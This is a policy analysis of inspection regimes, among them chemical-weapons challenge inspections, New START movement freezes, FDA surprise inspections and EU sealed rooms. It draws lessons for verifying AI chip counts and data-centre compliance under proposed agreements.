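In 1992, before the treaty opened for signature, some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections annually in its early years. Five years after it took effect there had been none, and participants in Tucker's workshop agreed that the first was long overdue. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had already held trial inspections, some with OPCW staff, and one exercise covered the whole process from the request to the final report.

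The trials revealed practical problems that the treaty's drafters might not have foreseen. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75% of what they heard. At American military sites, the briefings tended to be as uninformative as possible. In one British trial, the person playing the accusing state's observer had orders to gather intelligence, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding information.

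These exercises used teams of about ten people, a third of the number in the workshop's invented case. The hosts had also agreed to take part, so the trials could test whether honest states can protect their secrets, but not whether inspectors would catch a government determined to deceive them.

### Why states have not asked

Governments have held back even when they suspected breaches. At the treaty's first review conference in 2003, the United States accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons, which Iran denied. Cuba had earlier accused the United States of breaches at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

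Asada suggests several reasons, mostly from the US point of view. An inspection that found nothing might persuade the public that a guilty state was innocent, and make it harder to act against that state later. The accused state could retaliate by requesting an inspection itself, which would be awkward for the United States because its 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the treaty doesn't allow this. A request might also expose intelligence sources, or damage relations that a government values more than what the inspection would find.

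States can also take the less drastic step of asking each other for an explanation in private, and some have resolved concerns that way. Developing countries have tended to see a challenge inspection as a last resort after such talks, although the treaty does not require talks first. India objected to making challenge inspections routine and compared them to entering another person's house. The first request will look more hostile the longer states go without making one.

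Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013, gave members a much stronger reason to request a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites on 14 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. The workshop's timetable puts entry about six days after a request, so a request on 8 April would have got inspectors inside on the day of the strikes.

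The OPCW eventually reached a finding against Syria by another route, a special investigation team, which in 2020 found reasonable grounds to believe that government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

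Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator, and they want automatic triggers for AI inspections so that no state has to make the accusation. Syria, a Russian ally, fits this pattern. But Russia could not veto a request for an inspection and would have needed 31 votes to block one. The consequences an accuser could expect, including obstruction at the site and a quarrel with Moscow, probably did more to protect Syria.

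### Whether an unused right still deters

Defenders of the procedure can reply that it can deter violations without being invoked. A government considering a secret plant has to allow for inspectors arriving at any site within days, and may decide not to build it. Such deterrence would leave no record, so the absence of requests cannot prove that the procedure has failed.

But the threat depends on the chance of a request as well as on the quality of the inspection. Suppose a violator thinks there is a 5% chance of a request, and a 50% chance that the inspectors would then find something. The overall risk of being caught is 2.5%. Perfect inspectors would raise it only to 5%, while raising the chance of a request to 50% would bring it to 25%. These figures are invented, but after almost three decades without a request, a violator has little reason to think one is likely. Britain similarly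 argued within the OPCW that inspections would deter more if states used them regularly where they had serious concerns.

An inspection could also deter violations without producing proof. Participants in Tucker's workshop expected a violator to refuse entry to any building full of chemical munitions, because refusal would be less damaging than discovery. Inspectors were more likely to find inconsistencies than proof, and their report has to describe how much access they received. The participants therefore wanted accusers to say from the start that they were trying to clarify a concern, so that an inconclusive result would not seem to clear the accused state.

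Several proposals would have removed the accusation. In 1989, while states were still negotiating the treaty, Britain suggested inspections that any state could request without alleging a breach. Developing countries thought these too similar to challenge inspections and did not want more visits to their factories. In 2000, South Africa proposed something similar, a technical inspection between the routine and challenge kinds. As Asada notes, complementary access in nuclear inspections already works roughly like this, because the IAEA can ask to see a building without accusing the state of anything.

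Asada's own suggestion, which needs no new treaty, is that a state could request an inspection of a friendly country over a minor technical question about compliance. This would set a precedent and make the next request less of an insult. Participants in Tucker's workshop were warier, and thought that an unfounded request could harm the treaty as much as having no inspections.

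## Missile treaties that froze movement before inspection

American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases in July 1988, and visits continued under three treaties, with one gap, until 2020. Many of the missiles travelled on trucks, so a base could be emptied overnight, much as a data centre could. The treaties let inspectors wait until they had landed to name the base they would inspect. One hour after they named it, the host could no longer drive missiles out.

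### The three treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,500 miles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. START, signed in 1991, limited longer-range missiles and bombers. New START replaced it in 2011 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

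INF inspectors looked for missiles of a banned type, while START and New START inspectors mostly checked that there were no more missiles of a permitted type than declared.

START had 12 types of on-site inspection, according to an official analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. New START had two, partly because the two governments wanted a cheaper and simpler system, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains. Type One inspections covered bases with deployed weapons, and Type Two covered places such as storage depots. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year.

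### Landing first, naming the site later

All three treaties followed the same order. The visiting government announced that a team was coming and where it would land. After landing, the team leader named the site in writing, and an hour later the host had to stop missiles from leaving it. The host then took the team there.

| Step | INF | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before landing | 16 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
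| Leader names the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing | 4 to 24 hours after landing | Within 4 hours of landing |
| Movement freeze starts | 1 hour after naming | 1 hour after naming | 1 hour after naming |
| Team reaches the site | Within 9 hours of naming | Within 9 hours of naming | Within 24 hours of naming |

In the first round of inspections under INF and START, which checked the initial declarations, inspectors had up to 48 hours to name the site they would visit. START also gave the host 24 hours instead of nine to bring inspectors to a base for truck-launched missiles when they were checking updated data.

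START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* addressed several early signs of an inspection that can give the inspected side more warning. Each government kept a list of up to 400 inspectors, and the other had to issue them visas valid for at least two years. The two sides also agreed on flight routes in advance.

Delays at the airport also did less harm than delays at a gate. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, if either side found that someone had tampered with all the radiation detectors in storage, the team could put off naming the site for up to 12 hours while it checked them. The host did not yet know which site the team would inspect, so it gained no extra time to prepare a particular base.

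### A New START inspection hour by hour

Suppose American inspectors want to visit a Russian base for truck-launched missiles. The times of day below are invented. The intervals assume the United States gives the minimum notice and everyone then uses all the time allowed.

| Time | What happens | What Russia can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | The United States announces a team's arrival in Moscow | Move missiles at any base, without knowing which one the team will visit |
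| Tuesday, 16:00 | The team lands and escorts examine its equipment | The same |
| Tuesday, 20:00 | The leader names the base | Move missiles out of that base |
| Tuesday, 21:00 | The freeze starts | Move launchers around inside their areas of the base, but not out |
| Wednesday, 20:00 | The team reaches the base | Leave the launchers where they are |
| Wednesday evening | Staff declare what the base holds, and the leader chooses a missile to examine | Resume normal work with the launchers that the leader did not choose |

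Russia has 60 hours of warning before the inspection team arrives. It doesn't know which base will be inspected for the first 36 hours, and it may not move missiles out of that base during the last 23. That leaves one hour when it knows the base and can still legally move missiles out.

The same timetable would make a large difference at the data centre in the first section, where 20 crews can remove 40 servers an hour. With 60 hours' warning and no freeze, the crews could remove all 1,250 servers with almost 29 hours to spare. If they started only when the site was named, they could remove 40 before the freeze. An operator with 125 surplus servers would then still have 85 of them in the building, or all 125 if the crews needed an hour to assemble.

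### What had to stay

New START's freeze covered more than missiles. From a Type One site, the host could not remove:

- missiles, their first stages or their mobile launchers
- heavy bombers
- closed vehicles, containers or covered objects big enough to hold one of the weapons under inspection

The host also could not start adding or removing missile warheads, open closed silo doors, or send submarines out of the waters marked on the base's map. These rules stopped it from altering the weapons as well as moving them. The equivalent at a data centre would be a ban on taking GPU modules out of servers.

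The freeze applied only to vehicles large enough to hold a missile, so other traffic could still leave the base. A Topol, the main Russian truck-launched missile, is more than 20 metres long, so a delivery van could leave without being searched. A DGX B200, an Nvidia AI server, is about 90 centimetres long and fits in the back of an estate car. Freezing every closed vehicle that could hold one would stop nearly all traffic from a data centre, so someone would have to search vehicles instead of turning them back.

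The annex allowed some exceptions to the freeze. Some bases consisted of separate areas joined by roads that were not part of the inspection site. A missile canister on one of those roads when the freeze began was exempt until it entered the site during the inspection. The host could also carry out work to deal with an emergency involving a missile, launcher, submarine or bomber. A data centre would need a similar emergency exception, but an operator could abuse it, because a coolant leak is a believable reason to remove a rack at short notice.

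For almost a day after the freeze began, no inspector was at the base to enforce it. The United States relied on satellites, which have a fair chance of spotting a 20-metre missile on the road. The treaty banned removing missiles during the freeze, so a photograph of one leaving would have shown a breach, whatever the reason. A satellite photograph of a van outside a data centre would show very little, so a freeze there would depend on cameras or seals that the operator could not control.

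Teams also received maps of each base before they went, unlike the inspectors at Fallujah in 1991. The maps had to show the road and rail exits and every structure meant to hold the weapons under inspection.

### Counting against the declaration

Each New START missile carried a unique identifier on its first stage, and on its canister if it had one, which the owner could not change. At a base, inspectors could read the identifiers of all spare missiles that were there when the freeze on movement began. The count therefore applied to that moment, and a missile that arrived later could not make up for a missing one.

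The host applied the identifiers with its own technology, and inspectors read them from a spot that an escort chose. A dishonest host could in principle have put the same identifier on two missiles, much as prosecutors say the men in the Super Micro case put real serial numbers on dummies. Inspectors had a better chance of catching the duplicate if they saw both missiles within a few days. The treaty let a team go straight from one site to another, arriving no more than 24 hours after naming the second site.

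Inspectors who wanted to count warheads had to accept managed access. The host could cover each warhead, and each inspector could look for 15 minutes from no more than five metres away. If the host said that some other object on the missile was not nuclear, it could prove this with a neutron detector. Escorts measured the natural background, *b*, and then the object, which passed if its reading was no higher than

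*b* + 4√*b*

With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. Inspectors learned whether the object emitted more neutrons than chance would explain, and very little else about it. An auditor could use the same approach to check whether a covered machine contains a forbidden chip, if some measurement reveals the chip as reliably.

### Why withholding the name works

A long notice period helps a violator only if the violator knows which site will be inspected. Suppose a country keeps forbidden missiles at one of *N* declared bases, and inspectors choose a base at random without naming it in the notice. If the country clears the missiles from that base every time it receives notice, it does so *N* times, on average, for each inspection of that base.

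Brigadier General Gregory Govan, who headed the US On-Site Inspection Agency, said before START inspections began in 1995 that Russian teams would visit 38 facilities. With 38 sites and New START's 18 inspections a year, each site would be visited about once every two years. A violator that didn't know which site would be chosen would have to clear its base before every inspection, or 18 times a year. Each move would disrupt the base and give satellites and informers another chance to detect the violation. If the violator waited until inspectors named the site, it would have only one hour to clear the base.

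With two sites, inspectors would visit the one in violation about nine times a year, and half the clear-outs would have been necessary. With only one site, withholding its name is pointless. Belarus was close to the one-site case under START. It had inherited two bases for truck-launched missiles, at Lida and Mozyr, and an American team that announced a trip to Minsk had few other sites to inspect. Many countries and most companies have only one or two data centres large enough to be worth inspecting.

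The announcement of an inspection can also narrow the list of sites the team might visit. Under START it named the airport where the team would land, and each airport served a fixed set of sites. If two airports had served 19 sites each, naming one would have ruled out half of the 38. The announcement also listed the inspectors, so a host that recognised several submarine specialists could have reasonably guessed that the team would visit a submarine site.

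Withholding the name of the site to be inspected does little to protect records, because an operator with 38 data centres could delete the logs at all of them within minutes of the first announcement. A rule to preserve logs would have to take effect at every possible site as soon as the operator learned that inspectors were coming. An operator can keep its logs without interrupting any work, so such a rule is much less disruptive than a freeze on equipment.

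These rules also do not help with a site that the host has not declared. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a Soviet type that the INF Treaty was eliminating. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviet Union had not declared these missiles, so INF inspectors had no reason or right to visit them.

### When equipment is away for a good reason

Missiles and bombers often leave their bases for innocent reasons, so an inspection team could arrive to find almost nothing there. Under START, if the escort told the team before it left the airport that the chosen submarine base had no deployed missiles, the team leader had an hour to decide whether to go anyway, choose another site or take the team home. Going home did not count towards the year's inspection quota.

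Bomber bases had a more precise rule. If fewer than 70% of the bombers based there would be present during the first 20 hours of certain inspections, the escort had to tell the inspection team's leader. If the team went anyway, the escort also had to name the airfield where each missing bomber still in the country was located. This committed the host to a claim the other side could check by satellite or, in some cases, by going there next.

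Operators also send servers away for repair and move them between buildings. A similar rule would require the operator to say where any absent servers were before the auditors set off. An operator that had sold the chips would have to invent a location, which the auditors might then choose to visit.

### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty stationed inspectors at the gates of two factories all year instead of relying on visits. American monitors moved to the Votkinsk missile plant, west of the Urals, in 1988. Soviet monitors moved to the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The treaty gave each side the right to keep up to 30 monitors at the other's plant for 13 years. With permission and an escort, the monitors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant in their free time.

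Votkinsk was the harder place to check because it was still making missiles. The plant had produced the banned SS-20 and also made the slightly larger SS-25, or Topol, which was permitted (The Moscow Times, 2012). Americans had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant inside an SS-25.

Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through the monitored gate. Monitors could not enter the factory, but they could measure and weigh vehicles and look inside containers that supposedly held no missile. At Votkinsk, they could also X-ray missile canisters and have eight of them opened each year.

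Inspectors were already stationed at the plant, so nobody had to announce an inspection. Missiles went through the same checks at whatever hour they left. The plant could not gain time by holding up an inspection team at an airport, and no amount of warning would have helped it get a missile through the gate unseen.

A permanent watch at one site also needs fairly few staff. Keeping two people at one gate day and night takes 336 hours of work a week, or eight or nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. A group of 30 can cover that and still patrol the fence. But 100 sites would need 3,000 people, so permanent monitoring suits only a few important places.

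The monitors could observe and protest, but they could not stop a train. In March 1990, while the two governments were arguing over how the X-ray machine should work, Soviet staff took missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them. Because the monitors had seen the missiles leave, Washington could raise the matter at once, whereas inspectors relying on short-notice visits might never have known the missiles existed.

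Monitors at Votkinsk also checked only what left the site, which made sense for a factory that built missiles. At a data centre, monitors would have to check incoming goods too. They would learn which machines were in the building, but not what those machines were computing. Later sections consider proposals to put monitors or cameras at data-centre gates.

The Russian monitors left Magna in 2001, when the 13 years were up. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until START expired in December 2009, because START also provided for monitoring there. A U.S. Department of Defense list of START agreements includes one on monitoring the plant under both treaties at once.

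According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring, and Russia later rejected American efforts to restore it. New START instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before any missile left the plant, so that the United States could watch by satellite. Under this rule, the inspected side notifies the inspector. A similar duty would suit chip shipments, which operators usually plan well ahead, though someone would still have to check that operators had reported every shipment.

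### How the inspections ended

The INF Treaty worked as intended for the missiles that the two sides had declared. The cover photograph of *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows American and Soviet team leaders signing the report on the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991. Inspections ended on schedule ten years later. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Washington first raised the issue with Russia in 2013 and that Russia denies any violation. By 2013, INF inspections had been over for 12 years. Even if they had continued, inspectors at the old declared bases might not have found a new missile.

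The two sides carried out 328 inspections under New START. No team is publicly known to have caught the host moving missiles out during a freeze. The rule may have deterred cheating, or neither side may have wanted to cheat. Both governments also had a reason to be punctual that a private company would lack, because each was inspecting the other. If Russia had kept American inspectors waiting at an airport, Russian inspectors could have expected the same treatment in the United States.

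In March 2020 both sides suspended inspections because of Covid. In August 2022 Russia blocked inspections from resuming and complained that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) argues that the suspension only confirmed existing Russian policy.

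Washington responded by withholding some of its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. This denied Russia the treaty's benefits but did not get American inspectors into Russian bases. When the treaty's only permitted extension ran out in February 2026, nobody had carried out an inspection under it for almost six years.

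## Unannounced inspections of private companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually arrives unannounced at American drug factories, but for years it gave most foreign ones weeks or months of notice. In India in 2014 and 2015 it cut the notice to a day or less, and serious findings reportedly became almost 60% more common. Part of that increase may be because the FDA visited factories it already suspected. US and European law allows surprise inspections of private companies under certain conditions. The EU's rules for the most powerful AI models give officials access to documents and the model, but no right to enter the building where it runs.

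### Drug factories in India

The FDA sends investigators abroad because testing a drug at the border cannot reliably show whether the factory followed the rules. Denigan-Macauley (2019) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, told Congress in *Drug Safety* that the FDA announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead. Investigators based in the FDA's China and India offices made some unannounced visits, but they took part in only 27% of inspections in China and 10% in India.

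The companies also helped arrange the visits. Eban (2019), a journalist who obtained thousands of internal FDA documents, writes that hotel staff in India passed on investigators' itineraries and executives from different companies shared news in a WhatsApp group. Altaf Lal, who became head of the FDA's India office in 2013, persuaded the agency to stop giving long notice and make its own travel arrangements.

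The first visit under the new system, to a factory owned by the Indian company Ranbaxy, was due on a Monday in January 2014. The FDA officer planning it feared the date had leaked, so he booked flights outside the agency's travel system and sent two investigators on the Sunday instead. They went straight to the quality-control laboratory, where dozens of workers were backdating records of training, cleaning and laboratory tests. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. The FDA sent the company a warning letter and barred the factory's drugs from the United States.

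The investigators found so much partly because the factory expected them the next day. If they had arrived on Monday, they might have seen a complete set of records. If the factory had not expected them at all, they might have found only half-empty forms, which break the rules but are weaker evidence of fraud.

At another factory, investigators found perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that did not exist. A surprise visit alone might not expose such paperwork, just as it might not expose replica servers kept permanently in place, so inspectors had to ask to see the samples.

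### Notice or riskier factories

The most serious of the FDA's three inspection classes, "official action indicated", means that the agency found problems bad enough to justify regulatory action. Eban reports that the rate of these findings rose by almost 60% under the Indian programme, but she does not say how many inspections this figure is based on. According to GAO, the programme cut the notice period for some of the visits to one business day or less.

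The choice of factories is a bigger difficulty. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing*, the FDA selected sites it believed had significant problems. The committee's Republicans had no obvious reason to invent a detail that weakens the case for the programme, because they were criticising the agency for ending it.

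Selection could in principle account for the whole increase. Suppose that investigators find serious problems at 40% of suspect factories and 10% of ordinary ones, however much notice they give. If a quarter of their visits are to suspect factories, 17.5% of all visits produce a serious finding. Raising the share of suspect factories to 60% takes that to 28%, which is an increase of exactly 60% with no contribution from surprise. (These figures are invented, and the FDA's real mix of factories may have changed much less.)

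During the pandemic, from July 2020, the FDA announced all its inspections in advance, including those in the United States. The share of inspections with serious findings still rose, from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), which suggests that notice was not the main influence on findings. The number of serious findings did not rise, but the FDA had postponed most routine visits and was concentrating on urgent ones, including investigations of specific complaints, which are more likely to turn up problems.

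Comparing countries is no more reliable. The FDA has said that it finds serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, even though foreign companies receive advance warning. The gap probably reflects other differences between foreign and American factories rather than an effect of the warning.

The investigators' observations in India are therefore better evidence than the 60% figure. Workers were filling in old forms on a Sunday to prepare for an inspection, and more notice would have let them finish. This shows that notice can help companies hide violations, but not how often that happens.

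The FDA ended the programme in the summer of 2015. Eban writes that the agency gave no explanation at the time and was under political pressure to approve more cheap medicines. The FDA later told GAO that the programme had lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria, and that the agency needed to analyse the data it had collected. Both accounts could be true. If the FDA had decided at the start how to choose factories for comparison, the results would have been harder to dismiss.

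### A second pilot

In March 2022 the FDA began a better-designed comparison in India and China. It plans about 250 announced inspections, with at least eight weeks' notice, and about 250 that it classes as unannounced. Companies in the second group get up to 72 hours' notice, and some get less than an hour. Seventy-two hours is long enough to empty the example site in the first section through a single loading bay.

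By May 2024 the FDA had started 110 unannounced inspections and 32 announced ones. Travel restrictions, a new visa process and new security laws had slowed the work in China. The agency also sends two investigators to each unannounced inspection for safety, whereas most inspections used to need one. This adds to the cost and makes it harder to compare unannounced inspections with announced ones, because two investigators may find more problems than one would, even with the same notice. The FDA could remove this difference by sending two investigators to announced inspections too.

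Five hundred inspections is also a small sample for measuring the effect of surprise. Suppose that 13% of announced visits produce a serious finding, and that the rate is 60% higher, about 21%, for unannounced visits. With 250 visits in each group, the FDA would have roughly a two-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. With only the visits it had completed by May 2024, the chance would be less than one in five.

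The FDA expected the full evaluation to take several years. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* reports that in January 2025 the agency was still evaluating interim results. On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad anyway. It gave no results from the pilot in the announcement and justified the expansion mainly on grounds of fairness, since American factories get no warning. The agency makes about 3,000 foreign inspections a year, covering food and other products as well as drugs. *FDA warns four firms in India and Germany for GMP, BIMO violations* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes warnings that followed four inspections, two of them unannounced.

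### Why the FDA gave notice abroad

Neither the main US drug law nor the FDA's regulations require notice to foreign factories, according to *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. An FDA official had earlier given senators three reasons for giving notice, according to JD Supra. The agency wanted to confirm that the site did work the FDA regulates and to make sure the right staff and records would be there. It also needed the company's permission, because its legal power to inspect stops at the US border.

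The worry about going to the wrong place was reasonable, since about 40% of the inspections assigned to the FDA's China office in fiscal 2017 and 2018 were for establishments that were not subject to inspection. Staff then began telephoning newly registered Chinese companies to check their details, and by 2019 the share had fallen below 10%. These calls do not have to reveal whether or when an investigator is coming.

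Absent staff seem to be a manageable problem too. In the first phase of the second pilot in India, the FDA could not complete two unannounced inspections as planned. One company had gone out of business, and the other said it was not ready. The investigators went to a different factory the next day, again without notice.

Permission is harder to do without, but the FDA has a strong way to get it. US law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker refuses or delays an inspection, so the agency can keep the drug out of the country without proving that anything is wrong with it. A manufacturer that wants to keep selling in the US therefore has good reason to admit inspectors. A company that has already received its AI servers may have much less reason to do so, as with the US export checks described earlier.

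### When American inspectors need a warrant

In the United States, the main legal limit on surprise inspections is the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In September 1975 an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let the inspector into the working area without a warrant. Three months later the agency obtained a court order, and he refused again.

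In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a workplace-safety law was unconstitutional because it let inspectors enter businesses without a warrant. But inspectors do not need evidence of a violation to get a warrant if they can show that they picked the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A random draw from a list of data centres should meet that test.

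The government argued that requiring warrants would eliminate surprise. The Court answered that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company, so the inspector can still return unannounced. But a company that has just refused entry knows that the inspector will probably return, which gives it a chance to move evidence if that is easy to do. OSHA later changed its rules to let officers get a warrant before the first visit in some cases, such as when an employer has refused entry before. Auditors looking for servers or logs would also need to get warrants before their first visit.

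Some businesses are open to inspection without a warrant. The Supreme Court has recognised four "closely regulated" industries, which are liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Its reasoning is that anyone who enters such a trade knows that inspectors will come. Lower courts have treated drug manufacturing in much the same way. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the case about junkyards, three conditions apply even in these industries:

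- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme.
- The law must tell owners that inspections will happen and limit when, where and how inspectors search.

A data centre probably does not qualify today for the "closely regulated industry" exception, which allows some inspections without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to hotels, although cities had long licensed and regulated them. Congress could strengthen the case for including AI data centres by requiring them to hold licences and accept regular inspections, but the Court has warned against making the exception too broad.

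In the hotel case, Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court held that a hotel must first have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It suggested that an officer who reasonably suspected the hotel would tamper with the register could guard it until the hearing. The same approach could protect a data centre's logs, but guarding a server does not stop an administrator from deleting its files remotely. The officer would need a copy of the logs, or control of the accounts that can change them.

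### Penalties for a tip-off

A surprise inspection also depends on everyone who knows about it keeping it secret. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, anyone who gives unauthorised advance notice of an inspection faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. This can include a contractor or a friend who passes the news on, as well as government employees. The fine is too small to worry a large company, but the threat of prison may deter individuals from warning it.

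OSHA can itself authorise advance notice of an inspection, for example when the inspection needs special preparation or has to take place outside business hours. This notice normally can't come more than 24 hours before the inspection.

Coal mining shows why a ban on advance warning should still apply after inspectors reach the gate. At the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 people in April 2010, staff on the surface used to warn crews underground that inspectors had arrived. The crews could then correct violations while the inspectors travelled to them. Because the visits were unannounced, the crews' warning time came entirely from this access delay. A former superintendent pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included giving these warnings.

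### Sealed rooms in Europe

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, inspects companies it suspects of fixing prices or abusing their market power. Its officials arrive without warning, with a written decision that names the subject of the investigation. The company has a legal duty to admit them. If it refuses, the officials cannot force their way in, but they can ask national authorities, including the police, for help. Some countries require a judge to approve this help, and the Commission always needs a judge's approval to search a private home.

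These inspections often last several days, so the Commission has to protect the evidence overnight. Under Regulation 1/2003, its officials may seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. In May 2006 they locked documents in a room at the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German energy company, and put an adhesive seal across the door. The next morning, the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when somebody peels it off.

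E.ON suggested that vibration, an old seal or a cleaning product might have caused the marks. The Commission rejected these explanations and fined the company €38 million in January 2008, and the EU's courts upheld the fine. A broken seal was enough for a fine if the company had been at least negligent, and the Commission did not have to prove that anybody had entered the room or taken a document. This rule makes seals much more useful, because inspectors who find a broken one can rarely prove what was removed.

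The law limits the fine for breaking a seal to 1% of the company's annual turnover, while the fine for a cartel can reach 10%. A company with proof of a cartel in a sealed room might therefore pay less by breaking the seal and removing the evidence. The Commission can partly offset this by increasing the cartel fine for obstruction, but only if enough evidence remains to impose one.

A seal on a door does not protect data that people can reach over a network. During an inspection in Prague in 2009, the Commission told the energy company EPH to block several email accounts. Somebody restored access to one of them, and staff diverted incoming messages away from others. The Commission fined the company €2.5 million in 2012. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages after learning that an inspection was under way.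 The inspectors noticed the deletion and recovered the messages, but they might not be able to recover server logs that the owner has overwritten.

### Which AI laws let inspectors into a building

An evaluator with access to an AI model can send it questions, measure what it can do and perhaps examine its code, all from another country. But the evaluator cannot count the chips in a data hall or tell whether a second model is being trained in the next room. An inspector in the hall can count the chips but will learn little about how the model behaves.

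National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act's rules on AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation, Regulation 2019/1020, to these systems. Article 14 of that regulation requires EU countries to give their authorities the power to make unannounced on-site inspections and to enter premises that a company uses for its business. Whether they need a court's approval first depends on national law. The AI Act also lets them carry out the inspections remotely where appropriate.

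The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which include the largest language models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through a software connection or other technical means, and ask for the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. But the provisions on these models give the Commission no power to enter premises, even for models above the Act's computing threshold. An official may therefore have a clearer right to visit the maker of a recruitment tool than to visit the data centre where the tool's underlying model was trained.

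The Act as adopted in 2024 makes a partial exception when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and an AI system built on it. The AI Office then has the powers of a market surveillance authority over that system, including the power to enter premises. It is less clear whether the Office, when checking a chatbot, could use these powers to inspect the data centre where the company trained the underlying model. It could not use them at a data centre outside the EU, such as in Texas.

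California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not require an outside audit or give officials a right to enter a data centre. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

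Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar yearly audit of large developers' safety practices. Under this kind of requirement, the developer must hire an auditor to check its compliance. The two agree on dates and access unless the law sets them, so the auditor would normally arrive by appointment.

California's privacy rules go further than its frontier AI law by letting the state's privacy agency audit a business with or without notice. If the business does not cooperate, the agency can issue a subpoena or seek a warrant. The agency could use these powers against an AI company that mishandles personal data, but not to find out how many chips the company has.

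## What AI verification proposals say about inspections

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements include visits to data centres, but few set a deadline for admitting inspectors. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, gives a state 24 hours to admit them. Under a 2026 proposal for US export controls, owners would send selected chips to a US office within 24 to 48 hours in place of some visits. Other proposals provide for visits at short notice or in response to an alarm, but don't specify the number of hours.

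*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how the chip returns would work. The table compares both with four proposals used in earlier sections.

| Proposal | Notice | Access | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
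| Baker | Short and at random times, no hours given | Count chips, check a sample of identifiers, search other rooms | No rule |
| Wasil and colleagues | "Short notice" for challenge inspections, no hours given | Check identifiers, logs and hardware | Left to later work |
| Baker and colleagues | No hours given for inspections | Look for hidden clusters, check monitoring devices | Could count as a violation in itself |
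| Scher and colleagues | Up to 24 hours after a council decision | "Access", with no list of rooms or records | Council chooses a penalty |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | No hours given, but some visits start automatically | Left to later work | No rule |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Scheduled or unannounced visits; 24–48 hours to send a chip | Check a sample of serial numbers, test and photograph equipment | No rule for visits; a failed return leads to an investigation or a visit |

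### Short notice without a number

Baker described an inspection scheme in 2023 to show that reliable checks on AI chips could use methods already proven in nuclear arms control. He called the scheme "not a policy suggestion". Inspections under it would often come at short notice and at random times, to prevent cover-ups. Baker does not say how short the notice should be, or how long a site should have to keep a new chip before shipping it on.

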